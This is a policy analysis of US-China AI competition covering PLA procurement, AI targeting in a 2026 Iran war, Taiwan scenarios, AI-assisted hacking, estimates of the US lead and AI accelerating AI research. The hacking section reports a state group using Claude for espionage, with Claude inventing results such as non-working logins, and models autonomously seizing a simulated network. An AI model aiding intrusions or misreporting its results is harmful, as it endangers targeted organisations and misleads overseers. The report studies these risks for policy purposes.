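Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of the process, using more than 9,000 requests for bids that the PLA published in the same two years. Many of the requests aimed to weaken American advantages. The PLA wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, aim torpedoes more accurately and track satellites in orbit. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

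The PLA also requested software to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. It asked for a deepfake system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet.

Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were trials. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues don't know how well the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. The study is also hard for outsiders to check, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents as too sensitive.

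### DeepSeek in military hands

Some of the PLA's requests are for DeepSeek's models. Anthropic writes in its *2028* paper that the PLA is buying Chinese commercial AI, including DeepSeek models "deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles" and to support hacking. The CSET studies make more limited claims.

A patent application shows that someone wants to protect an idea, a tender shows that a military unit wants to buy something, and an award shows that it chose a supplier. None of these proves that soldiers have a working system. Reuters reviewed tenders and patents in 2025 but could not verify all the tenders that another research group had seen, according to its story in BusinessWorld. It did find PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei's AI chips.

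Public displays are better evidence that equipment exists. China's September 2025 military parade featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. But a parade can't show how well a drone would find a target while an enemy jammed its signals.

The PLA can use DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's cooperation, and it isn't limited to Chinese models. In 2024, researchers linked to the PLA described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

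The PLA also wants American chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2026 report found that the PLA was trying to get around export controls because Chinese processors still lag behind, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported that purchasing records from 2019 to 2025 show PLA-linked bodies seeking advanced Nvidia chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, treat such records as a reason to restrict sales. The records are good evidence that the PLA values American chips, but they don't prove that it received them.

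### Speed and error in the Iran war

The PLA has not used its AI in a major war, so the best evidence of what such systems do comes from the United States. Its Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, combines data from many sources to help officers find and choose targets. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

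That is one target every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The figure shows how little time officers may have for a last check. It doesn't measure how much time Maven saved, because planners usually choose many targets before a war begins.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

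The software could have worked as designed and still contributed to the error. If a database still lists a building as military after it has become a school, a faster system passes on the mistake sooner, and an officer with a long list of targets has less time to notice it. Trump and Xi reached an understanding in November that humans should be involved in military decisions, but that would not prevent this kind of error, because the person who approves a strike may rely on the same outdated data.

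The war is weak evidence of how much advantage AI gives, because American aircraft and missiles far outclassed Iran's, and AI might add much less against an equal. But it does show that the US military had already used a targeting system on a large scale. In 2023 and 2024, the PLA was still asking suppliers for trial versions of similar tools, though it may have classified systems that outsiders know nothing about.

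### A Taiwan crisis

If Chinese and American forces ever fight, it will most likely be over Taiwan. The Pentagon's latest report on China's military is dated 23 December 2025 (Erickson, 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*). It finds the PLA well on its way to meeting Xi's order to be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan by 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The Pentagon also sees the PLA relying more on AI, according to FDD's *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025).

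The Commission likewise reported steady progress towards the 2027 goal despite Xi's purges of senior officers, according to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. United Daily News reported from the same document that China is also developing ways to blockade or quarantine Taiwan without a full invasion. The Commission thinks the next 24 months could shape relations between China and Taiwan for years, according to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. The 2027 goal is a deadline for being ready, and neither report treats it as a date for war.

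Both bodies exist partly to warn Congress about China, so they are likely to stress the dangers. Much of what worries them has little to do with AI. For example, Fox News reported that the Commission's 2025 report counted roughly 350 new silos for intercontinental missiles.

AI would matter more for some military tasks than for others:

| Task | What AI could add | What China would still need |
|---|---|---|
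| Targeting | Combines satellite, radar and sonar data to find ships sooner | Sensors that survive attack, and enough missiles |
| Drones | Lets a few operators direct many aircraft or boats | Range, large numbers and factories to replace losses |
| Logistics | Improves loading plans and predicts which parts will fail | Ships and usable ports |
| Decisions | Summarises reports and compares options faster | Commanders with sound judgement and the authority to act |

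The largest gain might come from faster targeting. If Chinese forces spot an American warship moving at 30 knots but need 30 minutes to pass its position to a missile crew, the ship could by then be anywhere within 15 nautical miles. If AI cut the delay to five minutes, the ship could have moved only 2.5 nautical miles, and the search area would be 36 times smaller. The missile's flight time would add to both distances, and the American crew could use decoys or attack the satellites that found it.

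AI can do much less to help China overcome geography. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and few of Taiwan's beaches suit a large landing. An invading army would need to carry tens of thousands of troops across and supply them under fire. Taiwan's defenders could use AI too. Ukraine, which has a very small navy, has sunk or damaged several Russian warships with sea drones, and similar weapons would threaten Chinese transports.

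A blockade would rely less on AI. China would need enough ships to stop merchant vessels, and the result would depend on how long Taiwan's fuel lasted and whether other countries broke the blockade.

Bad forecasts could also make a war more likely. Probasco and colleagues worry that if the PLA relies on AI to interpret world events, it may misunderstand American signals. A system might misclassify a routine naval exercise as preparation for an attack, or lead Xi to believe that Taiwan would surrender quickly. According to the Commission, Xi's purges have given him more control over the decision to go to war than any Chinese leader since Mao. Few people could therefore question a bad forecast.

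An American lead in frontier models would help in such a crisis only if American forces used those models well. Probasco and colleagues warn that leading in generative AI doesn't guarantee that the US military will beat the PLA at using AI. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new capability, such as autonomous targeting, "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking tools, which are only software, but much less likely for a weapon that needs new radios, tests and trained crews. The PLA's own trial projects usually take months.

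### Hacking with AI

China's hackers were dangerous long before they had capable AI. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) lists the theft of US government personnel records, the theft of Equifax's data on about half of all Americans, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure. He told the Commission in April that most major break-ins exploited basic failures such as default passwords.

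In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions.

Some security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated how independently the AI had acted. They also complained that the company had not published the technical evidence that defenders normally share so others can check a claim and protect themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had invented some of its results, such as login details that didn't work. The company stood to benefit from the story because it sells AI for cyber defence and campaigns for limits on China, but it also embarrassed itself by admitting that spies had misused its product.

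Lohn accepts that the campaign happened and says the attackers used ordinary tools and techniques. He worries that AI can keep trying. Defenders usually put several barriers between an attacker and valuable data and don't expect any one to be perfect. If each of five barriers stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt in 100,000 gets through them all. A human team may never make that many attempts, but a program might. The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and that defenders never notice, so it overstates the attacker's chances.

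In April Lohn still called the danger "more hypothetical than realized". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, showing that AI can break into real systems, but there is still little public evidence that AI has greatly increased the damage done by Chinese state hackers.

The campaign also complicates the case for an American lead, because the Chinese group was using an American model. But using that model also allowed the company to catch the group, as happened with the police-linked ChatGPT user.

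### If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first

Anthropic has warned of what might have happened if China had been first to develop a flaw-finding model like Claude Mythos Preview. In its warning, Anthropic assumes the Party would have had access to the model and could have done serious damage with it.

The Chinese government would likely have access to a Chinese company's AI tool for finding software flaws, given the Party's power over Chinese companies. Since 2021 China has also required companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within 48 hours of learning of them, so officials might know about a flaw before anyone had fixed it. With such a tool, Chinese hackers could have collected flaws in secret while American companies had nothing comparable.

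The harm from this would have depended on how long China stayed ahead. Lohn thinks Chinese models usually trail by about half a year. If China had instead led by that much, its hackers would have had time to enter many networks and leave themselves a way back in.

Defenders got the head start. By Lohn's estimate, it would have lasted from April until about October 2026, though cyber tests of newer Chinese models such as Kimi K3 are a more direct check. Firefox's developers used the time well, but other software maintainers already receive more reports of flaws than they can handle.

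Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they install the patch. Some machines are hard to shut down for an update. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Lohn warns that an American lead in finding flaws could therefore give China many new ways to break in. Keeping Mythos private also gave China a reason to steal it.

The Mythos example supports the fairly narrow claim that a lead of several months in cyber capability is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems and can keep the model from being stolen. Some of the most useful steps don't require a lead. Lohn wants security rules for large AI developers and more staff for the government's cybersecurity agency, which has lost people to layoffs.

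Beijing can make Anthropic's argument against the United States, because the United States also hacks other countries and an American company decided who could use Mythos Preview. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening its swords. Chinese officials who agree have a strong reason to get a similar model as soon as they can.

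## What near-term AI can do and how far the United States leads

How soon Chinese hackers could have a model like Mythos Preview depends on how far Chinese developers trail American ones. The testing and intelligence work in the AI Action Plan should help Washington find out what AI will soon be able to do and how close China is.

### Why governments want early warning

Early warning gives defenders time. Suppose an American model becomes able to break into a common kind of company network in January, and Chinese open-weight models trail by seven months. Companies have until about August to strengthen their networks before anyone can download a model with the same ability. If the gap is four months, they have until May. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives this as one reason to measure the gap in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models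 on Cyber?*

Forecasts also help governments decide how to spend money. If models are about to find many more software flaws, for example, paying to fix them may do more good than paying for another search for more. A government that wants to slow AI development without losing its lead has to know how large that lead is.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from testing the newest AI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with modern protections and no deliberate way in. AISI gave the models a goal but no method. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

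A real company with good security would be harder to attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching for intruders, and a router fault let the models reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### How quickly forecasts go out of date

Predicting what the next model can do is harder than testing a finished one. AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*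 (2026) reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. METR, a non-profit, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

Anyone who planned defences around AISI's November figure would have expected less than half the growth that its February figure implied. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. A government that watched only China would therefore have missed one of the year's biggest surprises, which came from an American company.

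By May the newest models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's limited set, so AISI could no longer measure precisely how much the models had improved.

### What the evaluators can and cannot see

CAISI has unusually good access to American models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. It signed new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All of these agreements are voluntary, so a company could withhold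 a model from testing.

CAISI usually has to wait for Chinese models to be released before it can test them. It downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Chinese companies publish few safety results of their own. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine models had results available by launch day.

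US intelligence agencies might learn about unreleased Chinese models by spying, but outsiders can't tell how much they know. CAISI is supposed to work with the agencies on evaluations and assess rivals' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. It is also supposed to help ensure US dominance of international standards, so it takes part in the competition it measures.

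AISI has no such role in American policy, which makes it a useful check on CAISI. It has tested the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023, including Mythos Preview, but those tests reveal little about other abilities. METR's doubling time is similarly limited to software engineering. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one general index, which gives the broadest view of the models it covers but would not reflect a laboratory's secret breakthrough.

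US officials can see some of the most advanced American models months before the public does, but they may see the most advanced Chinese models only when Chinese companies choose to show them. An official who compares an unreleased American model with a released Chinese one will overestimate the American lead if the Chinese laboratory has a better model it hasn't released.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 as tests of foresight

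DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 erased about $1 trillion from American capital markets, and the chipmaker Nvidia briefly lost 17 percent of its value, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in late December, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 needed only about a fifth more training compute than V3. Analysts who had studied V3 might have guessed that DeepSeek could soon copy the "reasoning" method OpenAI had introduced in September 2024, in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

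CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after R1's release. It published its tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 much sooner after that model's release on 16 July 2026. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the coding ranking run by the model-comparison site Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. David Sacks argued that the US must not slow down AI with excessive regulation.

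*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's release, gave a less alarming picture. In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could already threaten small, badly defended networks.

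The joint test was a good measurement, but it came too late to serve as a warning. GLM-5.2 was a better clue. It had ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's list a month before K3 appeared, but American markets showed little interest in it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), written that month, called China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

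Investors may have overreacted to R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too strong. They rate K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 much higher, and say these models can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic makes its money from.

### Conflicting estimates of the lead

Estimates of the American lead range from 3 percent, a Bloomberg Intelligence figure reported by Mint, to more than a year. Artificial Analysis produced two very different results within a few months, which appear in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's latest estimate for hacking skills, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both hacking skills and general ability.

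| Estimate | What it compares | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, after September 2026 (Mint) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an Anthropic model on LiveBench, a set of mixed tests | 3% (81.1 against 83.4) |
| Artificial Analysis, August 2026 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*) | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5 | 3 points (60 against 63) |
| Artificial Analysis, late 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, by a new method | 18 points (47 against 65) |
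| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Barry, 2026 | Best open-weight model and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and an equally capable American model, general ability | About 6 months |
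| Trump, September 2026 | Not specified | A year or more |

### Why percentages and months disagree

The percentage-point gap between two models' scores shrinks when both get close to full marks, even if one is still much better. CAISI's scale of ability helps show why. It uses odds, meaning successes divided by failures, so a model that solves 90 of 100 tasks has odds of 90 to 10, or 9. If a Chinese model's odds of solving any task are always one-tenth of an American model's, the Chinese model has about a 47% chance on tasks where the American model has a 90% chance, and about a 91% chance where the American model has a 99% chance.

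| Test | American score | Chinese score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 9.1% | 40.9 |
| Easy | 99% | 90.8% | 8.2 |
| Very easy | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 |

The American model has the same advantage in every row, but the two look almost equal on the very easy test. GLM-5.2's results show a similar pattern, with 98.6 percent on one set of school maths problems, compared with 99.5 percent for Mythos Preview. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent.

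A gap measured in months doesn't shrink in this way. If today's Chinese model matches an American one from seven months ago, the gap is seven months whether both models scored 50 percent or 95 percent. Measuring in months fails only when a test is so easy that analysts can't tell which older American model the Chinese one matches.

Easy questions can't fully explain Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent gap, because a top score of 83.4 leaves plenty of room for a larger gap. Even measured by odds of success, the Anthropic model did only about 1.2 times as well. The choice of tasks must matter too. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85 on command-line tasks. Claude's odds of success were therefore 1.3 times as high. On long programming projects they scored 13 and 26, so Claude's odds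 were 2.4 times as high.

A gap measured in months can also mislead, because when the frontier rises faster, a follower can be fewer months behind and still be just as far behind in ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. These findings can both be right if the frontier has risen faster recently.

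### Which tests, which models and when

Chinese models do better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on nine public tests and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. According to Hindustan Times, Havard Tveit Ihle, the researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment who did the analysis, says Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

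They may also concentrate on fewer skills. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that the model's scores are genuine but that it is probably narrower than its American rivals. For example, Z.ai's main models have handled only text. A company with fewer kinds of customer can also focus its training on the most valuable tasks, and a buyer who needs only those tasks might find almost no gap between its models and American ones.

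People also confuse open-weight models with Chinese models, and cyber skills with general ability. Tom's Hardware, for instance, presented Barry's estimate as a gap in intelligence. The estimate is a fair measure of what a hacker could download, but the best Chinese model isn't always open-weight. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risks, and Alibaba offers its largest Qwen 4 model only as a service.

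Estimates of the American lead also depend on when they are made. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, each of which started when an American laboratory made an advance and pulled ahead. Others then worked out how to copy the advance, and open-weight models caught up about twice as fast in each new period. An estimate of the lead made just before an American release will therefore be much smaller than one made just after.

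That explains part of why the gap in Artificial Analysis's figures grew from 3 points to 18, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in between. But Artificial Analysis also added new tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Kimi K3 scored 60 in August, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, now scores 47. Moonshot is unlikely to have made its model that much worse, so most of the 13-point fall must come from the new method, and the two gaps can't be compared directly.

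### The likely size of the lead

Published tests support a US lead of roughly four to ten months in released models, probably closer to ten for long and unfamiliar tasks. Trump's estimate of a year or more is possible but lies outside that range. He may have been counting unreleased American models or relying on non-public intelligence. But he didn't explain his estimate, and as far as outsiders can tell, it leaves out unreleased Chinese models.

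The lead may be growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that it could reach nine months as Chinese laboratories find it harder to rent American chips abroad and to distil American models. In tests by the company Vals, however, a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of hacking tasks on simulated networks, compared with 81 percent for Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. But the models were following multi-step instructions, which requires less independence than a network like Zero Energy does.

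Industry predictions also differ. In June, Elon Musk, who runs an American AI laboratory, expected Chinese models to match the best models of that month by early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

### Compute and money

Compute is the largest American advantage. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
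|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 to 50 quadrillion | 18 to 25 times |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 2 times |
| Speed of reading memory | 4 terabytes per second | 19 to 22 terabytes per second | About 5 times |

The first row compares low-precision calculations, which developers use mainly to run models. To match the raw computing power Nvidia produces, Huawei would have to make roughly 18 to 25 of these chips for every one Nvidia makes. Connecting that many chips would waste some of their computing power. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory, which often includes running a finished model. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips despite these disadvantages.

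Chinese start-ups have much less money than their American rivals for chips of any kind. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and its rival MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Z.ai's revenue that year was only $105 million.

Investors are valuing Chinese AI companies more highly. CAISI found that Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July. But more than 1,100 language models are competing for customers in China, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry could lose money until 2030. A long price war would leave laboratories with less to spend on training.

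### Talent, electricity and data

Qian asks how much China's strengths could change the result during a slowdown of perhaps a year or two in American AI development. She answers "not much" for both talent and electricity.

China trains many excellent researchers, but a large number work in the United States, where people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in 2025. Qian says Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have too few chips for researchers to try many new ideas. Chinese laboratories are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. A stricter US immigration policy could send more researchers back to China, but they would need time to produce results and would face the same shortage of chips.

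Cheap electricity does help China run less efficient chips, but Qian considers advanced chips and memory the real limit at present.

China's surveillance data and large population don't give it a clear advantage in training data. Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese. Content on Chinese apps such as WeChat is closed to outsiders, and Chinese companies have little reason to share it with each other. Chinese and American laboratories therefore train their models mostly on the same Western web pages.

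Progress now depends more on the later stage, called post-training, in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training used about 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will use 55 percent by late 2026. Post-training requires specialised data, such as difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, and camera footage and chat messages are a poor substitute. Qian says China's industry for producing such specialised data is at a very early stage.

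### The best case for China

Qian's argument is convincing for a year or two but weaker over a longer period. If Huawei or another Chinese company learned to make good chips in large numbers, electricity could become the next limit, and China has shown that it can build power stations and grids quickly. The United States might then have better chips but not enough power to run them. China could also use more of its weaker chips and accept the higher electricity bill.

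China's manufacturing, and the robot-training laboratories that Chan described to Congress, could help it in robotics even without a breakthrough in chips. Developers in both countries could train language models on the same internet data, but there is no comparable public dataset on how to grip a part or repair a machine. A company whose robots work in thousands of factories can collect that data and keep it private. Nearby suppliers can also help the company modify the hardware when it fails.

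If robots become one of the main uses of AI, China could lead there while trailing on every test of language models. This is a forecast, and the number of robots a country makes is a poor measure of what they can do. Robots also need capable models to control them, and training those models takes compute, so American laboratories would keep some of their advantage. A better measure would be how many hours Chinese robots work in ordinary factories without help, compared with American robots doing the same jobs.

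## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting power

The United States is probably four to ten months ahead of China in released AI models. Those who fear Chinese dominance and those who hope for American dominance both assume that a country could turn such a lead into lasting power. That might happen if AI speeds up its own development so much that the follower never catches up. It probably won't happen if followers can keep learning cheaply from the leader, or if power depends more on how widely a country uses AI than on having the best model.

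### How a lead of months could grow

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Some sources, such as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reserve the term for AI that designs its successor without human help, but AI that only helps human researchers could also widen a lead. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could improve chips and expand their production as well as improve software.

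The process sustains itself only if research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose AI's ability doubles in a year, and this doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling takes three times as much work, it will need 18 months, so progress slows. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, it will need nine months, and the one after that less than seven. If this pattern continued, an endless series of doublings would fit into four years, but something else, such as a shortage of chips, would intervene first.

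Even a single speed-up could widen the gap. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and start working twice as fast. The table shows the gap in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months after the American speed-up | Gap if China never speeds up | Gap if China's pace doubles seven months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 19 | 14 |
| 24 | 31 | 14 |

In the last column, China is twice as far behind in ability but would still match each American model seven months later. If American progress kept accelerating, the gap in ability would keep growing, but the delay would stay at seven months. To make its lead permanent, the United States would have to use those seven months to stop China from catching up.

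For a lead in AI to become lasting power, it would have to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to impose its will on all rivals. Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used it to mean an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Ordinary military superiority falls far short of this. American conventional forces are much stronger than North Korea's, but the United States can't safely disarm North Korea because it has nuclear weapons.

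The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues, who report his view, doubt that anyone can know whether he is right, and compare people speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

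The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

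The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

AI capabilities can accelerate for reasons other than AI-driven research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an earlier acceleration to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. A new training method can give the leader a temporary boost, but followers can copy it, as DeepSeek did with R1.

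OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how often its agents finish the research jobs staff give them. From March to October, their estimated success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on jobs of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers handing over different jobs, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. People still supplied most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

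Agents can get much better at such jobs without speeding up a company's overall progress as much. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI found for the frontier, although the two figures cover different periods.

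OpenAI has also published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The reported loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, average uncertainty about the next word fragment fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

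METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. AI isn't necessarily improving seven times faster, because almost any improvement would look fast compared with the earlier period. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. OpenAI credits the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It still considers a rapid series of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

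Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that an internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed in the autumn or Kavukcuoglu was speaking imprecisely.

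Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts predict. An earlier finding supports him. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard automatic test.

AI appears to have sped up research substantially at Anthropic and by still unclear amounts at its competitors. None of the evidence shows that the process can sustain itself. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but was not confident in that finding. Chinese laboratories have published nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are speeding up too.

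### Why followers catch up more cheaply

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. METR studied a public contest in which volunteers have cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each one-percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A newcomer can read the published record and start with the ideas that worked.

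Knowledge about frontier models also spreads, because researchers publish papers and take what they know to new jobs. A rival that learns only that a method works still has a better idea of where to spend its money. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that revealing what drove the company's speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). He also called the information commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only reason for secrecy.

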